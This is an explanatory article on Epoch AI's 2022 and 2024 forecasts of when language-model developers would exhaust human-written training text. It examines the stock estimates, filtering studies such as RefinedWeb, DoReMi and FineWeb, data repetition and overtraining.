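# Epoch AI's 2024 revision of its forecast that AI would run out of high-quality training text

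## The 2022 forecast and where its "2026" came from

In November 2022 the research group Epoch AI forecast that developers of large language models (LLMs) would run out of "high-quality" training text before 2026 and "low-quality" text between 2030 and 2050. In June 2024 the same six authors replaced the two stocks of text with one, and expected developers to be using all the available public text written by people at some point between 2026 and 2032. The two papers are versions of a single entry on the preprint server arXiv, so an old citation of the 2022 forecast can easily lead a reader to the 2024 text. Both titles open with *Will we run out of data?*, but the subtitle changed from "An analysis of the limits of scaling datasets in Machine Learning" to "Limits of LLM scaling based on human-generated data". Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) also published the later version as a position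 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on the inputs to AI and uses the data to make forecasts. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering figures on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. The six people who wrote the forecasts were all on the founding team of seven listed in Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*.

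A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text called the training set. One token is about 0.8 of an English word, by the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the blog post that accompanied the 2024 version. Dataset size is the number of distinct tokens in the training set (the 2022 paper counts words instead), so repeated passes through the data don't increase it. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, processed about 300 billion tokens in training. Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, had a training set of 36 trillion tokens, according to the list of models in Epoch AI's *Dataset size trend*.

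Why should a larger model need more text? The 2022 forecast leaned on an answer that had come out a few months earlier, from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. A developer with a fixed budget of computation can spend it on more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or on more text, because the computation a training run needs is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the budget should build a model 5.5 times as large and give it only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and concluded that the two should grow in step, so that ten times the budget buys roughly three times as much of each. One of their three methods fitted a formula to the model's prediction error, or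 loss, L, for N parameters and D tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model (N) grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text (D) grows. Text can become a bottleneck because if D stops growing, the third term stays fixed. A developer can keep enlarging N for a while, but the gains fade.

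This work produced a practical rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, and training by it is called compute-optimal. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The rule is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget, a limit that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Many developers now deliberately overtrain, giving a small model far more than 20 tokens per parameter because it takes less computation to run afterwards, and this further increases the demand for text.

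### What counted as high-quality

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the growth of the text available for them. They knew that models did better when trained on books and scientific papers than on user-written text in general, but they had no measure of quality. They therefore followed practitioners and defined high-quality text as the kind that developers were putting into their best training sets in 2022: books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and filtered web pages. They suggested that each of these had already passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a paper, survival among dedicated editors for a Wikipedia article, or perhaps only upvotes on a Reddit link for a web page. They counted low-quality text separately because they knew of no research on how far a developer could substitute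 one kind for the other.

Three training sets served as templates: The Pile, an open collection from the research group EleutherAI; MassiveText, which DeepMind used to train Gopher and Chinchilla; and the set used to train Google's PaLM. Villalobos and colleagues described them as about 50% scraped user-written content, 15–20% books, 10–20% scientific papers, and less than 10% each of code and news.

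The datasets behind that average differ considerably. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports that its dataset is about 28% general web scrapes, 27% papers and other research writing, 15% books and 8% code. Court opinions, patents, subtitles and forum posts make up most of the rest. MassiveText's two web collections supplied 58% of Gopher's training text and books another 27%, according to the sampling shares in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). MassiveText has no separate share for scientific papers.

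Villalobos and colleagues therefore divided web text itself into high and low quality, according to whether a page had passed someone's filter, rather than separating books from the web. Selected web text was already the largest part of the high-quality category, in which they even included social media conversations.

### Nine trillion words

*Will we run out of data?* estimated how much high-quality text existed by counting three components of it and scaling up. The counts, given in the paper's appendix, are rough.

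For scientific papers, Epoch started with a published figure of 114 million English-language papers on the web in 2014. It raised that figure by half to account for growth since then and assumed 6,000 words per paper, which gave 0.6 to 1 trillion words. For books, it averaged two estimates, one based on yearly publishing figures and the other on the size of Amazon's Kindle store and the Internet Archive's library. One of the publishing figures has the remark "I don't trust this estimate" beside it. At 100,000 words per book, the average was 0.62 to 1.8 trillion words.

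The estimate for code was the vaguest of the three. Public archives held between 21 and 65 terabytes, and the authors assumed that about a quarter of this was actual source code and the rest was stored history. At their rate of 200 billion "words" per terabyte, the source code comes to roughly 1 to 3.3 trillion words, but the appendix gives a wider range of 0.32 to 4.2 trillion.

Added together, books, papers and code come to somewhere between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. The authors then assumed that these three would make up between 30% and 50% of any high-quality training set, as they did in the templates. (The two ends of that range match the two published mixes: the three add up to 30% of what Gopher read and to about 50% of The Pile.) The stock follows by division:

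high-quality stock = (books + papers + code) / (their share of the mix)

The lowest total with the highest share gives 3 trillion words, and the highest total with the lowest share gives 23 trillion. The published estimate is 9 trillion words (about 11 trillion tokens), with a 90% interval from 4.6 to 17 trillion words. This range is narrower because the guesses are unlikely to all err in the same direction.

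The estimate includes web text only as a fixed share of the total, with no count of web pages, so the limit depends on the supply of books, papers and code and the share they are assumed to make up. If the total is 9 trillion words and 40% of it is books, papers and code, that scarcer part is 3.6 trillion words. A developer content with 10% of such material could have had 36 trillion words from the same supply, provided there was enough good web text to fill the remainder. Epoch acknowledged this weakness in 2022, listing better ways of extracting good text from poor sources among the developments that could upset its estimate. Filtered web text later turned out to match curated collections, and in April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 with a training set of about 15 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the whole stock.

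In 2022, though, the figure looked alarmingly small. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens. Microsoft and NVIDIA had already built a model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens. On this count, the world's supply of high-quality text would be just about enough to train a model of that size compute-optimally.

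The estimate of the low-quality stock was much larger and much less certain. Villalobos and colleagues combined five models, ranging from the contents of Common Crawl (a public archive of scraped web pages) to all the human speech that any digital device has processed. The combined median was 7.4 × 10^14 words, about 80 times the high-quality stock. Its 90% interval ran from 6.9 × 10^13 to 7.1 × 10^16, a factor of about a thousand. (The caption of the table with these numbers mislabels them as high-quality.) Villalobos and colleagues were least confident in the two models behind the top of the range. They thought a single rich company such as Google could probably get about 10^14 words, and that getting 10^16 would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, phone calls and video meetings.

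### From a stock to a date

To estimate when the stock of text would run out, Villalobos and colleagues made two projections of demand. The historical projection extended the past growth of language training sets, which had doubled about every 16 months. The compute projection used an earlier Epoch AI forecast of how much computation developers would be able to afford to calculate the compute-optimal dataset size for each year. In both projections, "exhaustion" means the moment when the largest training set becomes as big as the stock. After that, training sets can grow only as fast as people write new text, which for high-quality text they estimated at 4–5% a year, in line with the growth of the world economy.

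The table gives the median year of exhaustion, in decimals of a year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| Stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.55–2025.75] | 2024.1 [2023.2–2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4–2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6–2048.9] |

The two projections give nearly the same date for running out of high-quality text because they differ little in their first few years. They diverge by the 2030s, and their dates for low-quality text are eight years apart.

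The date in the first row is so close to 2022 because the largest training set in October of that year already held about 2 trillion words. The high-quality stock was only four and a half times as large, a little over two doublings away. With training sets doubling every 16 months, a rough calculation from these central values gives a date in the second half of 2025. The paper's model used whole ranges and put the median more than a year earlier. Either way, the date is not very sensitive to the size of the stock, because finding twice as much text would delay it by 16 months.

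The year 2026 comes from the late end of the historical interval, not from any median in the table. The interval ends at 2025.75, which is the end of September 2025, and rounding that up gives "before 2026". The central estimate was 2024. If the interval leaves 5% on each side, as such intervals usually do, the modeled probability of exhaustion by the end of September 2025 was about 95%.

The paper's wording did little to make this clear. According to the abstract, the high-quality stock would run out "soon; likely before 2026". In the key takeaways just below, exhaustion "will likely happen between 2023 and 2027". Later the paper described it as almost certain before 2027 if trends continued, and the conclusion gave the date as "by 2026". These statements are compatible with one another and with the table, but a reader who took "likely before 2026" as a best guess would have been off by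 about a year and a half. In 2024, Epoch AI used the median when it described the 2022 paper as having predicted full use of high-quality text by 2024. The date range for low-quality text also varied, from 2030–2050 in the abstract to 2030–2040 in the conclusion.

The authors thought the matter serious. On their reading of the scaling laws, about half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years had come from more data, and a halt would slow AI progress. They also gave a long list of reasons why it might not happen. Developers might learn to get the same performance from less text. Computation might grow more slowly than forecast, text generated by AI might prove useful, and models might learn from images and video as well. The scaling laws themselves might be wrong, as had happened before. (On that last point a footnote in the paper has the history backwards. It has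 Kaplan and colleagues advising five times the text for ten times the computation, when the fivefold figure was for model size. The correction of 2022 had raised the estimated need for text, so it was no precedent for a correction that lowers it.)

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) were blunter in *Will we run out of ML data?*, the blog post that accompanied the paper. They wrote that all their conclusions rested on "unrealistic assumptions": that trends in the use and production of data would continue, and that nobody would make a major advance in data efficiency. They expected such advances if text grew scarce, because a shortage had never before given anyone much reason to look for them. If the assumptions held, the model made exhaustion of high-quality text before 2026 nearly certain. But in the post they put the chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the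 scaling of models by 2040, measured in training computation, at about 20%. This estimate, which does not appear in the paper, is the geometric mean of answers from some members of the Epoch AI team. It is an informed opinion rather than an output of the model, but it is the closest thing in the 2022 work to an all-things-considered forecast.

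## Why Epoch AI stopped counting curated and web text separately

The 2022 forecast assumed that every good training set contains a fixed share of books, papers and code. Villalobos and colleagues had dropped that assumption by their 2024 paper. They still thought that text varies in quality. A model trained mostly on books or Wikipedia should beat one trained on YouTube comments, and other researchers had improved models by removing duplicates and poor pages from their data. But Villalobos and colleagues still had no accepted measure of quality, so they settled for a "fairly vague working definition" under which one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it leads to higher performance.

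Under this definition, a text's quality depends only on how well a model trained on it performs, not on who wrote or edited it. A scraped web page might therefore qualify as easily as a peer-reviewed article, and by 2024 some experiments had tested whether web pages do.

### Cleaned web text against The Pile

The most important of these came from Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They needed trillions of tokens, more than hand-picked sources could supply, and cited Epoch AI's 2022 forecast as one sign of the problem. So they tested how good web text could become with better cleaning.

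*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* starts from the raw pages in Common Crawl, blocks adult and fraudulent sites, extracts the main text of each page and keeps only the English, which leaves 48% of the documents. Simple rules then remove spam, stray menu buttons and pages full of repeated lines, which leaves 23%. The last step deletes near-identical documents and any passage of more than 50 tokens that also appears elsewhere. Only a little over a tenth of the original documents remain, but they contain about 5 trillion tokens. The paper avoids using a trained classifier to judge quality because it might add bias.

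To compare datasets, the researchers trained models that were identical except for their training text. The table gives the models' average accuracy on six tests of common sense, reading and science, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mixed web and curated) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 (an older web dataset) | 55.7% | 59.6% |
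| English web text, unfiltered | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The same, filtered | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| The same, filtered and without duplicates (RefinedWeb) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Unfiltered web text did slightly worse than The Pile, but the cleaned version did better. In larger training runs, with up to 7 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, models trained on RefinedWeb alone matched the GPT-3 series and beat public models trained on The Pile.

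Much of RefinedWeb's advantage over The Pile came from cleaning, though, and had little to do with where the text came from. When Penedo and colleagues put The Pile through their own cleaning process, the score of the 1-billion-parameter model rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap to RefinedWeb. The cleaning also removed 66% of The Pile's text, a serious loss for a small collection. They had left Wikipedia, arXiv and similar sites out of RefinedWeb because they expected developers to combine it with curated corpora. The Falcon models were themselves trained on 84% web text and 16% curated text, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). None of the six tests in the table involved writing code. Still, the experiment is good evidence that cleaned web text can replace most curated text, which was enough to undermine the 2022 estimate.

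### The mix that DoReMi found

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, started from the other end. They took The Pile, with its 22 parts, and looked for better proportions in which to mix them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mix.
2. Train a second model of the same size, and keep raising the weight of the parts on which it lags furthest behind the reference model. The average weights over this run become the new mix.
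3. Train the full model, with 8 billion parameters, on the new mix.

The lag in the second step is the second model's loss on a text minus the reference model's loss. It is small both for trivially easy text and for text so unpredictable that no model does well on it, so the weight tends to go to text that a model can learn but has not yet learned.

The two general web collections in The Pile went from 24% of the mix to 71%. Papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, and the largest collection of books fell from 6.8% to 2.2%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix scored 6.5 percentage points higher on five tests, mostly of question answering, than the model trained on the default mix. It needed 75,000 training steps to reach the score that the other model reached in 200,000. It was also better at predicting text from all 22 parts of The Pile, including those that made up much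 less of the new mix.

The published weights for books, papers and code add up to about 44% of The Pile's default mix and about 11% of DoReMi's. The 2022 method used 40% for this share. Using 11% instead would make its estimate of training text nearly four times as large.

The mix DoReMi chose depended on the size of the second model and on the dataset, so 11% shouldn't be treated as the new correct figure. With a larger version of the second model, most of the added weight went to a different web collection, made up of pages linked from Reddit. On the dataset Google had used for its GLaM model, the method assigned 51% to web pages, 22% to conversations and 17% to books. Villalobos and colleagues summarize the work as showing substantial gains from raising the web share of The Pile to 40–70%. All these mixes kept some curated text, so DoReMi can't show that web text alone is enough, but it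 does show that the 2022 proportions were a habit of developers and that a forecast shouldn't have relied on them as a limit.

### How much of the web is usable

Once Epoch AI counted filtered web text as good, it needed to know how much of the web would remain after filtering. It measured this by how much text a developer has to discard to get the best performance. It took one figure from RefinedWeb and the other from *When Less is More*, a 2023 study by Marion, Wang and colleagues that was led from the AI company Cohere.

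Marion and colleagues took 7.6 billion tokens of Common Crawl that had already passed ordinary filters and had a large model score each passage by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. They kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the passages, from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, and trained new models with 124 million parameters on what was left. Keeping the middle half, which excluded the most and least predictable passages, worked best. The resulting model's perplexity on unseen web text was 0.97% lower than that of a model trained on everything. Keeping only the middle 30% lowered perplexity by 0.80%. Since the number of training steps was fixed, training made about nine passes through the retained half, compared with 4.4 through the full set.

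Villalobos and colleagues concluded from these two studies, with 95% certainty, that a developer can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text "without significantly compromising performance". They show no calculation deriving this range from the studies, and both figures they quote are questionable.

Epoch AI reports that RefinedWeb's filters removed around 30% of the data, but the RefinedWeb paper gives 50.8%. The 2024 paper also misdescribes an experiment by Marion and colleagues. A footnote describes ordinary filtering as cutting the crawl to 20% of its size and pruning as halving what remained, so that the best result used 10% of the original. But the 20% was a random sample, which Marion and colleagues took because training on the whole snapshot would have cost too much. Their experiment supports keeping half of text that has already passed a filter.

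A corrected calculation still falls within the range. If RefinedWeb's rules keep about 49% of the text and perplexity pruning keeps half of that, about 25% remains. This estimate is rough because the two filters may overlap and RefinedWeb removed duplicates after filtering rather than before. But the upper limit of 40% may well be too low. Pruning improved perplexity by only about 1%, so a developer who skipped it would lose very little and could use nearly half of the web text. In the same experiment with models of 1.5 billion parameters, even removing passages at random gave slightly better results than training on everything, so it is hard to conclude much from a 1% gain.

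Duplicate text could cause an error in the opposite direction. The usable share applies to deduplicated text, but the 2024 formula for the size of the web multiplies the number of pages by the average amount of text per page, without subtracting duplicates. In RefinedWeb, removing duplicates halved the text that remained after filtering.

The 10–40% figure is best read as an informed guess with a wide margin. It is the only part of the estimate that still separates good text from bad. Epoch AI no longer uses the fixed recipe, and it no longer estimates a separate stock of low-quality text or when that stock would run out. It also doesn't count books and papers separately, so they enter the estimate only to the extent that they are on the indexed web. But Epoch AI still treats most web text as too poor to use, and it describes the change as a fivefold increase in its estimate of "high-quality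 data", a category that is now much broader.

### Later tests of filtering

FineWeb, a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens from the AI company Hugging Face, would have made a convenient piece of evidence, and it is easy to assume that Epoch AI used it. The 2024 paper does not cite it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, described it in June 2024, the month in which the revised forecast came out. (Guilherme Penedo is the first author of both the RefinedWeb and the FineWeb papers.)

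Later evidence from FineWeb mostly supports the change. FineWeb is a publicly downloadable dataset that contains only English web text, and it is larger than Epoch AI's 2022 central estimate for all high-quality text. Models trained on it did better than models trained on other public web datasets. Those comparisons included only web datasets, so they don't show whether web text can replace books.

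FineWeb also shows how hard it is to measure the amount of distinct text on the web, because the total depends on what counts as a duplicate. After basic filtering, Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of the web. Removing duplicates across all the snapshots left 4 trillion, but models trained on the result hardly improved. Removing them only within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and this version performed as well as RefinedWeb. To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013, where the stricter method had deleted 90% of the text. The remaining 10% was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Presumably good pages stay online and appear again in later snapshots, so deleting every page that reappears leaves mostly bad pages in an old snapshot. Because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, its 15 trillion tokens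 include many repeated captures of the same pages.

The same team used a classifier to pick out the most educational pages and released them as FineWeb-Edu. It has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb, and models trained on it did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU. This makes the usable share hard to define, because a developer can train on all 15 trillion tokens, but a small fraction of them is far better than the rest for at least some purposes.

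Training many times on a little good text can work better than training once on a lot of mediocre text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared a reproduction of RefinedWeb with DCLM-baseline, a 2024 dataset made up of the 10% of those documents that a classifier scored highest. With the total amount of training held equal, ten passes through DCLM-baseline gave better results than one pass through the full RefinedWeb reproduction. This held for several amounts of training, the largest being a model of 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

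The result depended on stronger weight decay, a training setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero. Fang and colleagues used it to counter the memorization that repetition encourages. With the usual setting, ten passes through the same text gave an average score of 0.489 across 22 tasks, and doubling the weight decay raised it to 0.523. A single pass through ten times as much equally good text gave 0.550. Repetition therefore lowered the score, but by less than adding poorer pages did.

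Strict filtering did worse in Fang and colleagues' experiments when the selected text fell too far below the compute-optimal amount for the model. They think that when data is much scarcer than computation, a couple of passes through the looser dataset will probably beat many passes through the strict one, and they cite a similar finding for models trained on images and captions. Data would be that scarce if developers were using the full stock of text, as the forecast envisions, so they would have good reason to loosen their filters. If they did, the usable share of the web would rise as text ran short.

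Some researchers have meanwhile returned to judging text by quality, but as a matter of degree. Fang and colleagues also varied the number of copies of each document in the training data according to its score. They ranked documents by a classifier's rating and by how many duplicates each had on the web, since often-copied documents were better than average, much as in FineWeb. When they had far more text than they needed, taking one copy of each of the top documents worked best. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.0% on MMLU, against 42.2% with a random selection. When they had only about twice as much text as they needed, it worked best to include several copies of the best documents and fewer of the weaker ones. This method doesn't require dividing text into two stocks, because every document has some value and developers can go further down the list when a model needs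 more text.

A developer could also have a model rewrite poor pages instead of discarding them. The evidence on synthetic text in general is mixed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, mixing real and synthetic text can speed up training by a factor of five to ten in some cases, but the final model is no better than one trained on real text. This doesn't settle whether a page too poor to train on becomes useful once a model has rewritten it.

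### Are the gains from better data modest?

Later in the 2024 paper, when discussing ways around a shortage of text, Villalobos and colleagues judge data selection not very promising because "the gains tend to be modest". They note that Marion and colleagues' pruning helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and that another method was worth about as much as 20% more data. Villalobos and colleagues expect the share of text that makes a model worse to limit the benefit. Oddly, they also list DoReMi among the methods with modest gains, although they had earlier credited it with "substantially higher performance" and it had cut the necessary training steps by a factor of 2.6.

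Stanford HAI takes nearly the opposite view, that performance gains increasingly come from improving existing datasets rather than from acquiring more text. Its main example is weak, however. HAI presents Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many, and attributes this to pruning, deduplication and curation "alone". One of those benchmarks is the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, but HAI's own chart gives Olmo 3 a score of 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many answers wrong. In a longer account in the same chapter, HAI also credits a training curriculum that changed from stage to stage, so the example can't isolate the effect of the data.

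FineWeb-Edu and the experiments by Fang and colleagues provide stronger support for the same view. "Modest" fairly describes the 1% gain from perplexity pruning, but it understates what classifiers have achieved since. However, these methods get more out of each token by discarding most of the tokens, so they reduce the need for text without adding to the stock.

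## How the new stock gives the years 2026 to 2032

For the 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied an estimate of all the text on the public web by the share that is usable and by an allowance for training on the same text more than once. They then projected when training sets would reach that size.

### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Google doesn't publish the number of pages in its search index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from word counts. They measured how common each of 100 words was in RefinedWeb, looked up how many pages Google reported for each word, and scaled up. If a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should have about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 to 1,200 billion. The method is less reliable than it sounds, because the result counts came from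 Google's interface for programmers, which gives numbers about twice as high as the ordinary search page does for the same words.

The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published figure is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. It differs from the plain product of the inputs because it is the median of a simulation that gave each input a range. The ranges for pages and for bytes per token both extend further toward more text than toward less, which presumably raised the median.

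As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion across all years. The total includes social media and other pages that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web. They expected the indexed stock to grow by 0–10% a year, much more slowly than demand.

Applying the usable share and the allowance for repetition gives the effective stock:

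510 trillion × (0.1 to 0.4) × (3 to 5) ≈ 150 to 1,000 trillion tokens

In their blog post, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The paper's main chart shows about 400 trillion, but that is the stock in 2028, after a few years of growth.

### What a repeated pass is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much worse models perform when developers repeat training text instead of finding more. Developers had trained most earlier large language models on each text only once. The researchers trained over 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens, repeated four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical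 model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

From these runs they fitted a formula for D′, the amount of new text that would do as much good as U distinct tokens repeated R times after the first pass:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, so almost nothing is lost to repetition. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times the original, and further passes can never raise that above 16 times.

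Villalobos and colleagues inferred from this a maximum gain of 3 to 15 times. They lowered the top of the range to 5 because a gain of 15 times would take a very wasteful number of passes, and developers typically make between one and four. The formula gives roughly three to six passes for a gain of 3 to 5 times.

More recent work suggests that 5 is optimistic for compute-optimal models. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with actual runs on new text, mostly using models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as new text. But at around 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth half a new one after four or five passes, so five passes were worth about three times the text. At 300 tokens per parameter, the average fell to half after about ten passes, which were worth about 5.5 times the text.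 About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check did worse than a single pass through the same text, which the 2023 formula rules out. The forecast concerns models many thousands of times larger than these, so the allowance for repetition is an extrapolation whichever study it is based on.

### When demand reaches the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand from the largest known training sets of the time, which were typically around 10 trillion tokens. As in 2022, they made two projections. The historical one is based on about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, across which training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude).

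The other projection again starts from the computation, C, that developers will be able to afford. Combining C = 6ND with the compute-optimal ratio, N = D/20, gives

D = √(20C/6)

A hundred times the computation therefore requires only ten times the text. This projection stays close to the historical one until around 2030, then rises more slowly because chips, electricity and money limit how far computation can grow.

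The final forecast weights the two projections equally. Demand reaches the effective stock in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. At 2.4 times a year, demand takes 3.9 years to grow from 10 to 300 trillion tokens, which roughly reproduces the median.

Villalobos and colleagues define dataset size as the number of distinct tokens, but they compare it with a stock that already counts every usable token three to five times. The comparison works better if dataset size means the number of tokens processed in training, as it does in the formula for computation. Under that definition, a model at the crossing point would train several times on something like 100 trillion distinct tokens.

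### The effect of overtraining

The 2028 median assumes compute-optimal training. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With the same amount of computation, a larger dataset requires a smaller model, so the amount of text needed rises by a factor of √5, or 2.2. Demand grows by about that much in one year, so the stock would be fully used in 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 needs ten times the text and moves the date to 2025.

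How far would a developer want to go? Villalobos and colleagues sketched an answer with a model of profit:

profit = I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

Here I is the number of tokens the developer sells, P is the price of each (in units of computation), 2N is the computation needed to generate one, and 6ND is the computation needed for training. The more tokens customers buy, the more the developer gains from a small model. When demand responded only weakly to price, the most profitable policy was close to compute-optimal. When demand responded more strongly to price, the most profitable policy was to overtrain by about 5 times. When it responded strongly to both price and quality, this rose to about 100 times at the scale of the largest models of the day.

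Epoch AI considered overtraining by 5 times reasonable. Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by about 11 times and the 8-billion version by close to 100, but developers tend to overtrain their largest models by less, because the extra training is expensive.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has become less useful because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on one such model with 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion, treats 100–200 tokens per active parameter as close to compute-optimal. At that ratio, the same amount of computation would use two to three times as much text as the 2024 formula gives, so full utilization would come about a year earlier, even without overtraining.

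### How much of the delay comes from merging the stocks

Epoch AI moved its median from 2024 to 2028 for several reasons. A rough calculation, not Epoch AI's own, can separate the effects of the two main ones. It assumes that training sets contain 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024 and grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, and that four passes over the same text are worth four times as much text. It also assumes that the merged stock is a fifth of the indexed web, or about 100 trillion tokens.

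| Stock | Size in tokens | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 high-quality stock, one pass | 11 trillion | early 2024 |
| 2022 high-quality stock, four passes | 44 trillion | late 2025 |
| Merged stock, one pass | 100 trillion | second half of 2026 |
| Merged stock, four passes | 400 trillion | early 2028 |

Merging the stocks delays the date by about two and a half years, and repetition delays it by about another year and a half. With steady exponential growth, each change adds the same delay whichever is made first, so repetition would have postponed the date forecast in 2022 by about a year and a half even if Epoch AI had kept a separate high-quality stock.

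The split between web text and repetition depends on the inputs, and Epoch AI's own figures give a different one. In the blog post, Villalobos and colleagues attribute a fivefold increase in the stock to web text and a further increase of 2 to 5 times to repetition. Multiplying the old stock, which they round to 10 trillion tokens, by these factors gives 100 to 250 trillion, less than the 300 trillion they announce in the same post. The fivefold increase also implies 50 trillion tokens of usable text, which is 10% of their estimate for the indexed web and the bottom of their range. With these factors, web text adds a little under two years to the forecast, and repetition adds between one and two.

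Some of the increase attributed to web text may come from counting more languages. The 2024 estimate covers web pages in all languages, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues read the 2022 forecast as being about English, and that forecast counted only English scientific papers. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, and restricting the merged stock to those pages would make it run out nearly a year sooner.

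Faster growth in demand had the opposite effect. Epoch AI used a growth rate of about 1.7 times a year in 2022 and 2.4 times a year in 2024. At the old rate, a stock of 400 trillion tokens would have lasted until about 2031. The faster rate therefore moved the date about three years earlier, which more than offset the delay from merging the stocks.

The new median of 2028 is four years later than the old median for high-quality text but earlier than both old medians for low-quality text, 2032 and 2040. At the new growth rate, even the low-quality stock estimated in 2022, equivalent to about 925 trillion tokens, would last only until 2029.

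### After full utilization

Villalobos and colleagues expected progress to continue after a single model's training needed as much text as the effective stock could supply. Developers could keep enlarging the model while holding the dataset fixed, which is called undertraining. They estimated that undertraining with 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equal to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more computation. This would extend progress by three to six years, at a declining rate, before it leveled off.

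Other sources of human-made data would not help for long. Ten million people writing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media might bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens. Using them would gravely violate privacy, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that it would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. They estimated that all the world's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and video to about 1,350 trillion, which is also too little to change the forecast much.

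Epoch's researchers had higher hopes for text generated by AI. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The evidence that training on such text helped was strongest in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers, and mixed elsewhere. The researchers also pointed to more efficient training. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, though they didn't know how much of this came from using less data. They thought developers were likely to overcome the shortage, so their claim that public text written by people can't sustain scaling beyond the 2020s doesn't imply that AI will stall.

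### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

In one sense Llama 3 confirmed the 2022 forecast, because its 15 trillion training tokens exceeded the estimated stock of high-quality text in 2024, the median year forecast for this to happen. But the 2022 model also implied that training sets would then grow by only 4–5% a year. In April 2025, Qwen3 had 36 trillion tokens, well above even the top of the 2022 interval for the stock, about 21 trillion. The forecast of demand held up, but the estimate of supply was too low. Llama 3 alone couldn't have shown this, because 15 trillion was still inside the interval and a large training set can include text that counted as low-quality under the 2022 paper's definition.

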